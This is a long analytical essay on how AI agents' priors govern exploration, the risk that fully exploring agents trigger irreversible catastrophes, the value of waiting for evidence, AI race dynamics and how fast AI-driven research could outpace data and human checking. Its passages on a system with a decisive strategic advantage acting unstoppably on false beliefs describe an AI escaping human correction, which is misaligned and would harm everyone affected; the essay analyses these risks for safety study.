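An agent that suspects traps has good reason to leave some options untried, which is why Cohen and colleagues call AIXI's caution reasonable. But the agent's estimate of where an untried option leads has to come from its prior, perhaps with some help from experience elsewhere.

Small working models show the same dependence on the prior. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, ran approximations of AIXI on a 10 × 10 grid with a single reward dispenser hidden on one tile. An agent whose prior allowed for only one dispenser stopped exploring after finding it. Another agent's prior treated each tile separately, so finding a dispenser on one tile didn't affect its beliefs about the rest. That agent kept looking for dispensers that didn't exist, and earned less. If the grid had held a second, better dispenser, the first agent would have missed it.

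### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter's "dogmatic prior" shows how far the prior can restrict exploration. Take any computable policy π, however foolish, and an ordinary universal prior ξ. Then define a punishing world ν, which produces exactly the observations and rewards that ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows π. The first time the agent departs from π, its reward drops to 0 and stays there. The dogmatic prior is the mixture

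ξ′ = (1/2) × ν + (ε/2) × ξ

where ε is a small positive number. The weights of a universal prior may add up to less than 1. Scaled up to a total of 1, they give the punishing world a share of 1 ÷ (1 + ε), which is about 99% if ε is 0.01.

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it sees. The likelihood ratio between them is 1, so the punishing world keeps its 99% however long the agent lives. At each step the agent compares

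expected value of following π = the value that π has under ξ

expected value of departing from π ≤ (1 ÷ (1 + ε)) × 0 + (ε ÷ (1 + ε)) × 1 < ε

It therefore conforms whenever it expects more than ε from doing so. It departs from π only when it has almost nothing to lose.

Leike and Hutter apply this to an agent that earns a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly. Suppose that π gets every third bit right and the others wrong. An agent with the matching dogmatic prior will average 1/3 per bit, while random guessing would average 1/2. The agent may be able to work out the other bits, but it expects to lose all its future rewards if it ever predicts one of them correctly. An agent that cared only about the next reward would not get stuck this way, because deviating from π on a bit that π gets wrong could not lower that reward.

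The dogmatic prior is still universal, since every computable environment keeps some positive probability through ξ. It is also nearly harmless for prediction. With ε at 0.01, an interpreter of about 7 bits can run the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one, so the limit on a passive observer's mistakes rises by only about seven. But an agent with the same prior can make the same mistake forever, which is why Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI can have no theorem like the one that limits how much the choice of programming language matters for prediction.

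They also examine Shane Legg and Hutter's proposed measure of intelligence, which is an agent's average value over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the test uses AIXI's own prior. But an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible on a test that uses a different prior. Under some universal priors, always doing nothing scores almost as high as any policy can.

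Nobody is likely to choose a dogmatic prior by accident. Leike and Hutter describe their choices as "unlucky or adversarial" and call the machines that define these priors unnatural. A Bayesian agent does become strongly asymptotically optimal if its environment is ergodic, its prior includes only ergodic environments, and it gives weight to an ever longer future as time passes. Testing the environment thoroughly takes a fixed number of steps, which become a negligible part of the future the agent cares about. Leike notes that without the growing horizon, an agent can be stuck with a dogmatic prior even in an ergodic environment.

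A much milder prior has a similar but weaker effect. Suppose the agent assigns 10% probability to the punishing world. It then multiplies the value of any other policy by 0.9, so that policy has to look about 11% better than π before the agent will try it. The 10% never falls while the agent follows π, although a single unpunished departure would reduce it to zero. Beliefs of this kind are common and often sensible. An engineer who thinks there is a 10% chance that removing a safety device will destroy the plant leaves the device in place, and so never learns whether removing it is dangerous.

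### When the agent tries everything

An obvious fix is to make the agent explore more than its expected reward justifies. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends adding a method such as Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random, weighted by its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then picks again. The agent can't get stuck with a dogmatic prior, because sooner or later it will pick an environment where some other policy is better. But if it believes a door has a 1% chance of leading to treasure and a 99% chance of killing it, it will walk through the door about once in every hundred picks.

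Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, instead use an optimistic agent, which acts as if it were in the most rewarding environment that its observations have not yet ruled out. If there are finitely many candidate environments and all are deterministic, the agent eventually acts optimally, and there is a limit on how long this takes. With ten candidates and a discount of 0.9 per step, it falls short of the best achievable value by more than 1% of the maximum on at most about 460 steps. Here too, "achievable" means achievable from the agent's current situation, so the limit still holds if the agent tries for a high reward and permanently loses access to better outcomes.

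*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) solved an open problem by showing that an agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. The agent, Inq, goes on "expeditions" of every length, choosing the ones it expects to learn most from, and explores less as it expects to learn less. Its prior leaves only a finite amount to learn, so its rate of exploration falls to zero and its value approaches the best achievable.

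A year later the same three researchers proved that such a guarantee carries a risk. Their theorem assumes that the real environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action has a value approaching 1. An event is accessible infinitely often if a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which some fixed course of action would have at least a fixed chance of making the event happen. If the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 every event, including the agent's own destruction, either happens or stops being accessible.

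The proof is short. Suppose there is a red button that the agent could press infinitely often, but that it presses only five times.

Imagine a rival environment that is identical to the real one until the sixth press, and then gives the maximum reward forever. If a computer program can describe the real environment, then a slightly longer one can describe the rival, so the agent's guarantee has to cover both. The agent never presses the button a sixth time, so it sees the same things and acts in the same way in either environment. In the rival, it passes up a value of 1 again and again while its own value stays below 1 by some margin. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument works for any other finite number of presses, so the agent must press the button infinitely often. If each press has a chance of at least δ of destroying it,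 then

chance of surviving k presses ≤ (1 − δ)^k → 0

An agent with the weaker guarantee does little better. Every event either happens to it or stops being accessible at regular intervals. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that can no longer reach its own destruction "incapacitated", because anything able to act freely in the real world, such as a person or an autopilot, can also destroy itself. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly by jumping from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and never tried, although it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have had to jump.

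The theorem covers any event, so the red button might start a war or release a pathogen. It could be good for such events to become inaccessible. People would be glad if nuclear war became impossible, and a capable agent might help make it so. But the theorem gives no reason to expect that the agent will make such an event impossible before trying it.

### How far does the dilemma reach?

An agent that explores too little may never correct the mistakes in its prior, but one that explores enough to be sure of correcting them will eventually enter any trap that stays within reach. This dilemma is strict only for agents that have unlimited time and must do well in every computable environment, and real systems meet neither condition.

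The theorem does not give a time by which the agent will be destroyed, just as the convergence theorems do not give a time by which its beliefs will reach the truth. Consider an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t. It will explore infinitely often, but only about 14 times in its first million steps. If each exploration has a one-in-1,000 chance of destroying it, its chance of survival will take roughly 10 to the power 300 steps to fall to one half, which is longer than any machine will run. If the chance is one in ten, however, the agent has a 53% chance of being destroyed in its first 1,000 steps, and the next 999,000 steps add only about 23 percentage points. Such an agent explores most often when it knows least, so a serious danger is most likely to destroy it early.

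No one has to build an asymptotically optimal agent. The child who didn't jump gave up the guarantee of doing well in worlds where people can fly, but lost nothing because people can't fly. Cohen and colleagues suggest that researchers look for a different guarantee, and they propose an agent that leaves its exploring to a trusted mentor. But any agent that avoids some experiments must still rely on its prior to decide which possible worlds to neglect.

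Developers can also let an agent make mistakes in a simulator, where a crash only requires a restart. This works well for driving or flying, since engineers understand the physics. Genewein and colleagues write that systems such as weather, living organisms, economies and societies may be impossible to simulate precisely enough. If so, the experiments have to run in the real world and in real time.

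Training over many restarts can also teach an agent to give too little weight to ruin. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) warns that the average over many runs can differ from the outcome of a single run over time, and reports that leading algorithms fail a simple example of this. Suppose each round of a gamble multiplies the agent's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Average wealth grows by 5% a round, so after 100 rounds it is about 130 times the original stake. But a single run with 50 wins and 50 losses leaves the agent with about 0.5% of its stake. A system that learned to maximise the average over a million simulated runs would take this gamble every time, even though it has only one run in the real world.

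Reversibility offers better protection. Leike calls an environment recoverable if an agent that has acted badly can switch to the best policy and the loss from switching late shrinks over time. In recoverable environments, asymptotic optimality does imply that regret grows more slowly than m, provided the agent's discounting meets certain conditions. A programming agent that works on a backed-up copy is close to this situation because it can undo almost anything it does. Some safe exploration methods allow only actions that will probably let the agent return to its current state, but the agent has to know beforehand which actions it can undo. If it tries 1,000 actions and each independently has a 99.9% chance of being reversible, there is a 63% chance that at least one is not.

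The strongest reason to think the dilemma is less serious in practice is that real systems don't start out ignorant. A language model has read about poisons, explosions and bankruptcies, so it doesn't need to try them. A theorem supports this. Leike explains that a Bayesian agent may explore too little on its own, but can learn enough to act optimally from a history produced by someone who explored enough. Human records are such a history, and people died in much of the exploration they describe. Genewein and colleagues suggest a similar remedy for the arbitrary choice of programming language in a universal prior, which is to collect as much data as possible from interesting sources and train on it.

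This remedy covers what people have already tried and whatever a system can infer from that by sound theory, but much less of what a superintelligence might be the first to do. Cohen and colleagues argue that better AI might stop self-driving cars from crashing but won't by itself solve the problem of safe exploration. Their pessimism seems excessive for dangers that people already understand, because simulators and records can take the place of dangerous experiments. But the contrast with cars holds for an unprecedented action that affects the whole world. A car maker can learn from thousands of crashes because each one leaves the other cars on the road, while a mistake on a global scale may leave no chance to try again.

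## Why not wait until the evidence is in?

An agent that can neither undo an action nor safely try it out can still postpone it and keep learning in other ways. Decision theorists measure the benefit by the value of information, the gain in expected utility from learning something before choosing.

### When evidence is free

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that looking at free evidence before choosing never lowers an agent's expected utility. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to two forerunners, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by Hosiasson.

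value of choosing now = highest, over all acts, of [sum over e of P(e) × expected utility of the act given e]

value of looking first = sum over e of P(e) × [highest, over all acts, of expected utility of the act given e]

An agent that looks at the evidence first can pick the best act for each possible result, while an agent that chooses now must pick one act for all of them. The agent that looks first could still pick that same act whatever the result, so it can't do worse. It does better if some possible result would change its choice.

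Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, objects that the conclusion does not hold in general, because the proof depends on several assumptions. For example, gathering evidence must use no resources and must not affect whether the acts succeed. A general who sends out scouts may alert the enemy and so make an attack less likely to succeed.

The theorem also requires the agent to have precise probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that it doesn't extend to agents with imprecise ones, given plausible rules for how they choose. Suppose an agent is offered a bet that gains 2 if a fair coin landed heads and loses 1 if it landed tails. The agent accepts a bet only if it looks good under every probability the agent considers reasonable. It knows nothing about an unrelated yes-or-no question, so its probability for "yes" ranges from 0 to 1. Someone offers to tell it whether the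 coin and the answer match (heads and yes, or tails and no). Whatever the reply, its probability for heads will then also range from 0 to 1, and it will turn down a bet it would accept now.

Even with precise probabilities, an agent calculates the value of looking from its own prior. This matters as soon as looking has a price.

### Paying to find out

Suppose an act gains 1 if it is safe and loses 100 if it is not. The agent can act now, or it can pay 0.1 to wait one period, learn for certain whether the act is safe, and then decide. If p is its prior probability of disaster,

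expected value of acting now = (1 − p) × 1 − p × 100 = 1 − 101p

expected value of waiting = (1 − p) × 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 − p

Waiting is better than acting now when p is above 0.1%.

| Prior probability of disaster | Act now | Wait, then decide | Never act | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.9495 | 0.8995 | 0 | Act now |
| 0.5% | 0.495 | 0.895 | 0 | Wait |
| 50% | −49.5 | 0.4 | 0 | Wait |
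| 95% | −94.95 | −0.05 | 0 | Never act |

Waiting one period would settle the question, but the agents at the two extremes don't wait. If the act is dangerous, the agent that started at 0.05% loses 100 to save 0.1. If it is safe, the agent that started at 95% gives up a gain of 1 and never finds out. Whether an agent gathers the evidence that would correct its prior therefore depends on the prior itself.

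If the loss from waiting were 0.001 instead of 0.1, every agent with a prior between 0.001% and 99.9% would wait, including both of these. Weaker evidence would make fewer agents wait. If waiting exposed a dangerous act only half of the time, and never raised a false alarm about a safe one, it would be best only for priors between 0.2% and about 1.8%. If it exposed a dangerous act only one time in ten, waiting wouldn't be best for any prior. So an agent facing a question that data can't settle has little reason to wait, unless it expects a new kind of data.

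### Keeping a choice open

Economists have studied the same problem in decisions about land. A government that builds on a wilderness can't restore it, and may later discover that people value it more than anyone expected. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and work by Claude Henry published the same year showed that the prospect of learning gives undeveloped land an extra value. Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only when there is uncertainty, the decision is irreversible and there is an opportunity to learn.

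If the agent with a prior of 0.5% ignored what it could learn by waiting, it would value waiting at 0.395, the value of acting now minus the loss from delay, and would act at once. The quasi-option value, which is the extra value of waiting that comes from learning, is 0.5 and raises the total to 0.895. For the agent with a prior of 0.05%, the quasi-option value is only 0.05, half the loss from delay. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, relates quasi-option value to Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's theory of investment, in which a firm may do best to postpone a project that it already expects to be profitable.

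The prospect of learning doesn't always favour caution, however. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, warns that some conclusions about option value change when the choice is a matter of degree instead of all or nothing. Larry Epstein had given a general condition in 1980. Let x be how much of an irreversible action the agent takes now, let q be the probabilities it will hold after learning, and let J(x, q) be the best value it can then expect. Better information favours

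a smaller x, if the slope of J with respect to x is a concave function of q

a larger x, if that slope is a convex function of q

Better information spreads the agent's possible posteriors further apart. This lowers the average slope if the slope is a concave function of the posterior and raises it if the function is convex. If the function is neither, better information can raise or lower the average.

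Expecting to learn more can be a reason to use more now. Suppose a hospital has 300 doses of a medicine it can't replace. Next month an outbreak will reach one of two towns, and that town will need 100 doses already in place. If the hospital won't find out which town in time, it has to keep back 200 doses, but if it will, it can keep back 100 and use the other 200 on today's patients. A superintelligence that expected to use its resources much better later might also be right to spend more of them now.

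Option value can be a reason to act early, because waiting sometimes closes off options. A country that keeps polluting may permanently destroy an ecosystem, whereas it could cut pollution now and resume later if the pollution turned out to be harmless.

### What a delay costs

The example assumed that delay causes a loss of 0.1, but real estimates of that loss depend heavily on whose interests count. In his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom observed that stars are irreversibly burning through energy that an advanced civilization could have used to support worthwhile lives. But if future people count as much as present ones, a very long delay can be worthwhile when it makes their existence more likely. Suppose the usable future lasts a billion years and each year is worth the same. Raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point would then justify a delay of at least ten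 million years.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people who are already alive, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, since it could keep everyone's death rate as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Launching it at once raises life expectancy if the chance x that it kills everyone satisfies

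(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%.

A second model lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and k the rate at which the risk falls. Setting the gain from a little more safety equal to the cost of a little more delay gives

risk at which to launch = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + k)

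If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, k is about 0.105 and the launch should happen when the risk reaches about 19%. Someone who puts the present risk at 5% would launch now, someone who puts it at 20% would wait eight months, and someone who puts it at 50% would wait more than nine years. The 5% and 50% estimates are only about 2.9 nats apart in log-odds. If research halved the risk every year, the launch point would fall to 3.4%, so people's assumptions about the pace of research matter as well.

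Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study a finished but undeployed system. In several of his scenarios, the best course is to reach that stage quickly and then pause for a few months or years.

He also considers people who don't know the initial risk and give equal probability to seven values from 1% to 99%. They run a test each time research has cut the risk by another fifth, and a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The best policy is then to launch early if tests go well and late if they don't. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.05 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the wait by two years but slightly raises the risk. Each test is weak evidence, though, because a system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time.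 A pass therefore multiplies the odds in favor of the lower risk by only 1.125. If the risks stayed fixed, it would take six passes to double those odds, and the initial assumption would keep much of its influence.

The philosophical objections are more serious. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the analysis leaves out future generations and most of what living people care about beyond their own well-being. He thinks most people would refuse a thousand-year life if it carried even a 1% chance of extinction, and that nobody should take such a step without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. A critic in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* added that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the view as a complete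 ethics but thinks it may be part of a more plausible one.

The 97% figure seems to result from the narrow ethical assumptions. Bostrom says in a note that the risk could also represent the expected share of people who die. On that reading, killing 97% of humanity so that the other 3% could live 1,400 years would be acceptable under the model, because 3% of 1,400 is 42, which is more than 40. Still, people die because of delay, and an agent that ignored this would wait too long.

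Waiting can also leave people exposed to dangers already under way. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of running an AI system of a given ability, which accumulates every month, from the danger of building a stronger one, which depends only on how far ability advances. A pause stops the second danger but not the first, so it helps only if people use the time to build protection. In Gan's main scenario, keeping the monthly risk below a set ceiling requires halving the danger of the final system nearly six times. That takes at least 17.2 months with all computing power devoted to safety, out of the 30 months that a deadline set by a rival allows for all development. Full-speed development leads to catastrophe 75% of the time. Doing the safety research first can cut this to 8%, even if the research is considerably less productive than expected. These figures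 come from forecasters' judgements, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much protection a month of research provides.

In the two-period example, suppose the act would also prevent some other disaster, which has a chance b of striking during the wait and causing a loss of 100. The agent should then wait only if p exceeds b by at least about 0.1 percentage points. It now has to compare two small probabilities, and may have little evidence about either.

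### A rival who won't wait

Suppose next that a rival might take the same action while the agent waits. The rival would keep the gain, but both would lose 100 in a disaster. If there is a 10% chance that the rival acts, the agent should wait only when its prior probability of disaster is above 0.22%. If there is a 50% chance, that threshold rises to 1.2%. If the rival is certain to act, waiting is never better. For example, with a 50% chance of disaster, acting is worth −49.5 and waiting is worth −50, even if the delay itself causes no loss. Raising the loss from a disaster to a million would not change this, because the agent faces the same risk of disaster either way.

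*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) shows how a race to develop advanced AI can lead rivals to act rather than wait. In the usual theory of investment, a greater risk of failure makes waiting more attractive, and rivals may all hold back. Tan argues that this changes when the first to succeed takes nearly everything and a failure ruins everyone, because the loss from ruin then cancels out of the comparison between acting and waiting. Rivals may then act even though each expects to lose by it, and Tan calls these cases the "suicide region".

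The argument holds only if the rival will act whatever the agent does. Tan discusses a model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon in which mutual restraint is stable if the expected harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. If one side's restraint leads the other to hold back too, the harm from ruin no longer cancels out when the agent compares acting with waiting. Tan replies that their model describes the choice to begin a race, while his own describes a race already under way. But if a second attempt adds to the danger, an agent that holds back makes everyone safer even if the rival goes ahead.

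An agent's estimate of what its rival will do also depends partly on the agent's own prior, and mistaken suspicion is enough to make it hurry. One of Tan's remedies is to give both sides the same share of the prize whoever acts first. Neither would then gain by acting first, so both could wait for evidence.

### Agreements that need uncertainty

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that rivals may be able to agree on such a division only before they know who would win. Similarly, nobody will insure a house against a lightning strike that has already happened.

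In the main example, the United States and China each have a 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Each side values resources by their base-10 logarithm, so 10,000 units are worth 4 and 1 unit is worth 0. The gamble is therefore worth 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units, while an equal split would give each side 5,000. Since the two sides would accept as little as 200 units between them, a deal creates a surplus of 9,800. If p is the probability that the United States would win,

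surplus = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p))

| Probability that the United States would win | Surplus from a deal |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 |
| 90% | 6,016 |
| 95% | 3,688 |
| 99% | 879 |

Both sides should expect the surplus to shrink as they learn more, because the surplus is a concave function of their probability, and their probability today equals its expected value tomorrow (as in the proof of Doob's theorem). For example, if they start at 50% and the next news will move them to either 10% or 90%, the surplus will fall to 6,016 either way.

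This is consistent with Good's theorem, which covers a single agent whose options stay the same while it gathers evidence. Here the evidence can remove the option of sharing, because a side that learns it will win no longer has a reason to share.

The example depends on strong conditions. Both sides must dislike risk. If they valued every unit equally, the gamble would already be worth about 5,000 units to each, and an equal split would add nothing. They must also roughly agree on the odds. If each were 95% confident of its own victory, each would demand about 6,300 of the 10,000 units, and no deal would be possible. Overconfident priors could therefore prevent an early agreement.

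Forethought describes similar deals between individuals. Some would insure cautious people against ending up poor, and others would depend on unsettled moral questions. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that some moral theory is correct under which each unit of resources can do 100 units of good instead of one. Ava cares whether the theory is correct and Ben doesn't, and each will have 50 units of resources either way. Ben promises Ava all his units if the theory is correct, in return for 6 of hers if it isn't. Ben gains slightly on average, and the good that Ava expects to do rises from 545 units to about 1,040. They would need someone to judge whether the theory was correct, and Forethought suggests an AI system they both trust.

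Enforcement is the main practical weakness of a deal between great powers. Once one side is confident it could take nearly everything, it has a strong reason to break its promise, and sanctions would no longer deter it. Forethought suggests that the two sides could grow in step, so neither could win with a single move, or build AI systems that would enforce the terms even against their makers. Forethought is more hopeful than not that some combination would work. But the parties would have to rely on these mechanisms early in an intelligence explosion, before anyone had tested them much.

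The deeper objection is that people would make enormous decisions before they understood what they were giving up. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. To reduce this danger, Forethought proposes limiting how much anyone can commit, perhaps to 10% of their eventual claim, and cancelling deals that later prove to have been unwise given what people knew at the time.

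These safeguards would keep some of the benefits of waiting, and without them the case for early deals would be much weaker. The parties could also agree to review the terms later. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty, for example, provided for a review after 30 years. But a side that has pulled ahead by then can demand better terms, and the prospect of renegotiating may lead both sides to race for a stronger position beforehand.

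## Could a superintelligence's actions outrun its data?

The speed of AI progress partly determines how long anyone has to gather evidence before a major commitment. Researchers call the rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence a takeoff. A fast takeoff lasts days, weeks or months, and a slow one years or decades.

The speed of improvement also affects how far ahead one project can get. Suppose two projects improve at the same rate, with one three months ahead. If their systems' ability, by some measure, doubles every year, the leader's system is 19% better. If it doubles every month, the leader's is eight times better, and if it doubles every week, about 8,000 times better. A large enough lead would amount to what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. Rivals normally limit the damage from a false belief. A company that misjudges its market loses customers, and a government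 that misjudges a war meets resistance. Nobody could stop a system with a decisive strategic advantage from acting on a false belief.

### Fast thought and slow observation

More computing power lets a machine think faster or run more copies of itself at once, but it doesn't make a patient age faster. If a system thinks 1,000 times faster than a person, it does about 2.7 years of thinking in a day but receives only one day of new observations.

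| Observation | Time it takes | Thinking done meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| A one-minute chemical test | 1 minute | 17 hours |
| Bacteria growing overnight | 12 hours | 1.4 years |
| A crop's growing season | 4 months | about 330 years |
| Five-year follow-up in a drug trial | 5 years | 5,000 years |
| How children raised with AI turn out by age 40 | 40 years | 40,000 years |

An agent can gather data faster by making many observations at once. In the earlier example of small trials, the agent that started at 50% needed 691 clean results before it would risk a loss of 1,000. At one trial a day that takes almost two years, but 691 laboratories could finish in a day. This works only if any harm would show up within the day. Following 1,800 patients for one day each gives about as many patient-days as following one patient for five years, but it can't reveal a side effect that takes four years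 to develop. Trials on the same day also share conditions, so if they run in summer they would all miss a fault that appears only in winter.

A fast thinker doesn't have to act as soon as it finishes thinking. It could think about a drug for 5,000 years and still wait for the trial to end, although delay has the drawbacks already described. Whether it would wait may depend on how its developers make it value future rewards. Many reinforcement learning agents discount future rewards by a fixed fraction per step of their own operation. If a system discounted by 1% for each year of its own thinking, a reward one calendar year away would be worth about 0.004% of the same reward now, and it would almost never wait. Developers could avoid this by basing the discount on calendar time instead.

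### What thinking can settle

Thinking alone can resolve some uncertainty. A system may already have all the information it needs to work out whether a proof contains an error, or what a known theory predicts for a new alloy. But existing evidence may not be enough to determine whether a new drug damages the liver after three years.

Discoveries in physics have sometimes waited for better reasoning and sometimes for new data. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed. Einstein explained the discrepancy with general relativity in 1915, 56 years after the data became available, and a much faster thinker might have done it in days. But general relativity left open whether the expansion of the universe is speeding up or slowing down. Astronomers learned that it is speeding up only in 1998, by observing distant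 supernovae, and nobody could have worked this out from the data available in 1915.

Information theory states the limit exactly. Let H be the hypothesis in question, D the data a system holds, and f any computation it performs on the data without looking at the world again. Write I(H; D) for the average amount of information, in nats, that D provides about H. Then

I(H; f(D)) ≤ I(H; D)

This is called the data-processing inequality. No amount of analysis can extract more information about H than the data contain.

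Suppose the existing records contain 5 nats of evidence that an act is safe, and human analysts have extracted only 1. A superintelligence might extract all 5 in an afternoon. In the earlier example, an agent with a 1% prior probability of disaster needed 2.3 nats, so it could act. An agent that started at 50% needed 6.9, so it would still be 1.9 nats short however long it thought. Thinking faster lets each agent reach the posterior implied by its prior and its records sooner, but the two agents may still choose differently.

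Thinking does help with one of the most serious faults a prior can have, which is leaving out the true hypothesis. A system that can search possibilities for the equivalent of centuries is less likely to overlook it.

### Three frames of a falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, argues in *That Alien Message* (2008) that people greatly underestimate how much a better reasoner could infer from a little data. He imagines an unusually intelligent humanity that receives a message from outside its universe, with long gaps between the parts, and works out much of the senders' physics from very few parts. He claims that an ideal Bayesian reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame.

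This is less absurd than it sounds. Picking out one theory from all those that take 1,000 bits to describe requires about 1,000 bits of evidence, and an uncompressed one-megapixel colour image contains 24 million bits. Most of those bits are irrelevant to the laws of physics, but three frames are enough to estimate the apple's acceleration.

Webcam frames of a falling apple are not enough to choose between Newton and Einstein, though. The two theories' predictions for the apple differ by roughly one part in a billion, which no webcam could detect, so their relative probabilities would still depend on the prior. Yudkowsky allows for this, adding that general relativity might not be the reasoner's leading hypothesis. The example makes a good case that a superintelligence would need little data to think of the right theory, but a weaker case that it could quickly become confident in it.

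A superintelligence could also choose its experiments. A well-designed yes-or-no experiment can eliminate half of the remaining hypotheses, so 20 of them can identify one hypothesis among a million. All 20 can run at once, because if the hypotheses are numbered in binary, each experiment can reveal one of the 20 digits. But if each experiment takes five years, the superintelligence would still have to wait that long for the answer.

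The best argument that data wouldn't constrain a superintelligence seems to be that it would start with most of humanity's recorded evidence. Many slow processes have already happened billions of times. A superintelligence could learn how smoking affects 70-year-olds from the records of people who smoked for 50 years, without waiting for today's children to grow old. It could also combine records that no person has ever read together, such as weather reports, hospital files and old surveys.

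### No records of a superintelligence at work

This head start is least useful for predicting the effects of a superintelligence's own actions. All existing records come from a world in which people made the important plans, so they contain no direct evidence of how an economy behaves when machines run most of it, or how several superintelligences would treat one another. Theory and analogy can fill part of the gap, but they have the same weaknesses here as they do for any catastrophe that has never been observed.

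A system that changes the world quickly can also make its evidence outdated. Suppose it redesigns an industry every year and studies the effects of each design for five years. The first results will describe a design it replaced four years earlier.

Evidence about AI systems already goes out of date in this way. In 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, reports that METR identified three recent unreleased models. Anthropic finished training the first in July, the second in August or September, and the third in September or October. If the first model had a fault that took six months of use to appear, Anthropic would have trained both of the others before anyone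 saw it.

### How fast is AI research speeding up?

METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress during one year of observing the world as it used to make in two. That is still very far from a ratio of 1,000 to 1.

METR attributed most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, to the use of AI in research, and ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as a cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion. Its measure relies on tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement. Before the report came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful,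 so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

OpenAI's available figures suggest a smaller change. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI estimates leading models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on an internal version of an index by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's own estimate, for the period since late 2024, is 14 points a year, so OpenAI's figure is about 17% higher.

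OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Some of the improvement may reflect changes in which tasks researchers chose to delegate. Most of the central ideas behind OpenAI's latest models still came from people, although one researcher doubted that this would last.

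People at OpenAI still set priorities, assess results and decide what to deploy, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). While they do, a person has a chance to catch an agent's false belief before it leads to a major decision. But the amount of work to check is growing quickly. The iXBT article reports that OpenAI's agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, up from 0.5. A researcher who spent an entire eight-hour day checking that work would have about 84 minutes for each eight hours of it.

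Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that popular forecasts rely too much on benchmarks with clear right answers. Naam found that the length of the tasks OpenAI's agents can complete with 80% reliability in the company's real work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than in the *AI 2027* scenario or in extrapolations from METR's benchmark results. This is a good reason not to use benchmark trends to predict when AI will reach a given level of ability. It is weaker evidence against a later acceleration, which would depend on what happens once AI does nearly all of the research.

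### If AI takes over AI research

Forethought examined that possibility in 2025, in its work on a "software intelligence explosion". Better software lets the same computers do more research, which produces still better software, so progress could accelerate even if nobody built more chips. Forethought's central quantity, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. In the simplest model, where research effort grows in proportion to software efficiency,

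length of each doubling = 2^(1/r − 1) × length of the previous doubling

The table assumes that the first doubling takes three months. Ten doublings are an improvement of about 1,000 times.

| r | Length of the tenth doubling | Total time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.6 years | 13 years |
| 1 | 3 months | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 1 month | 19 months |
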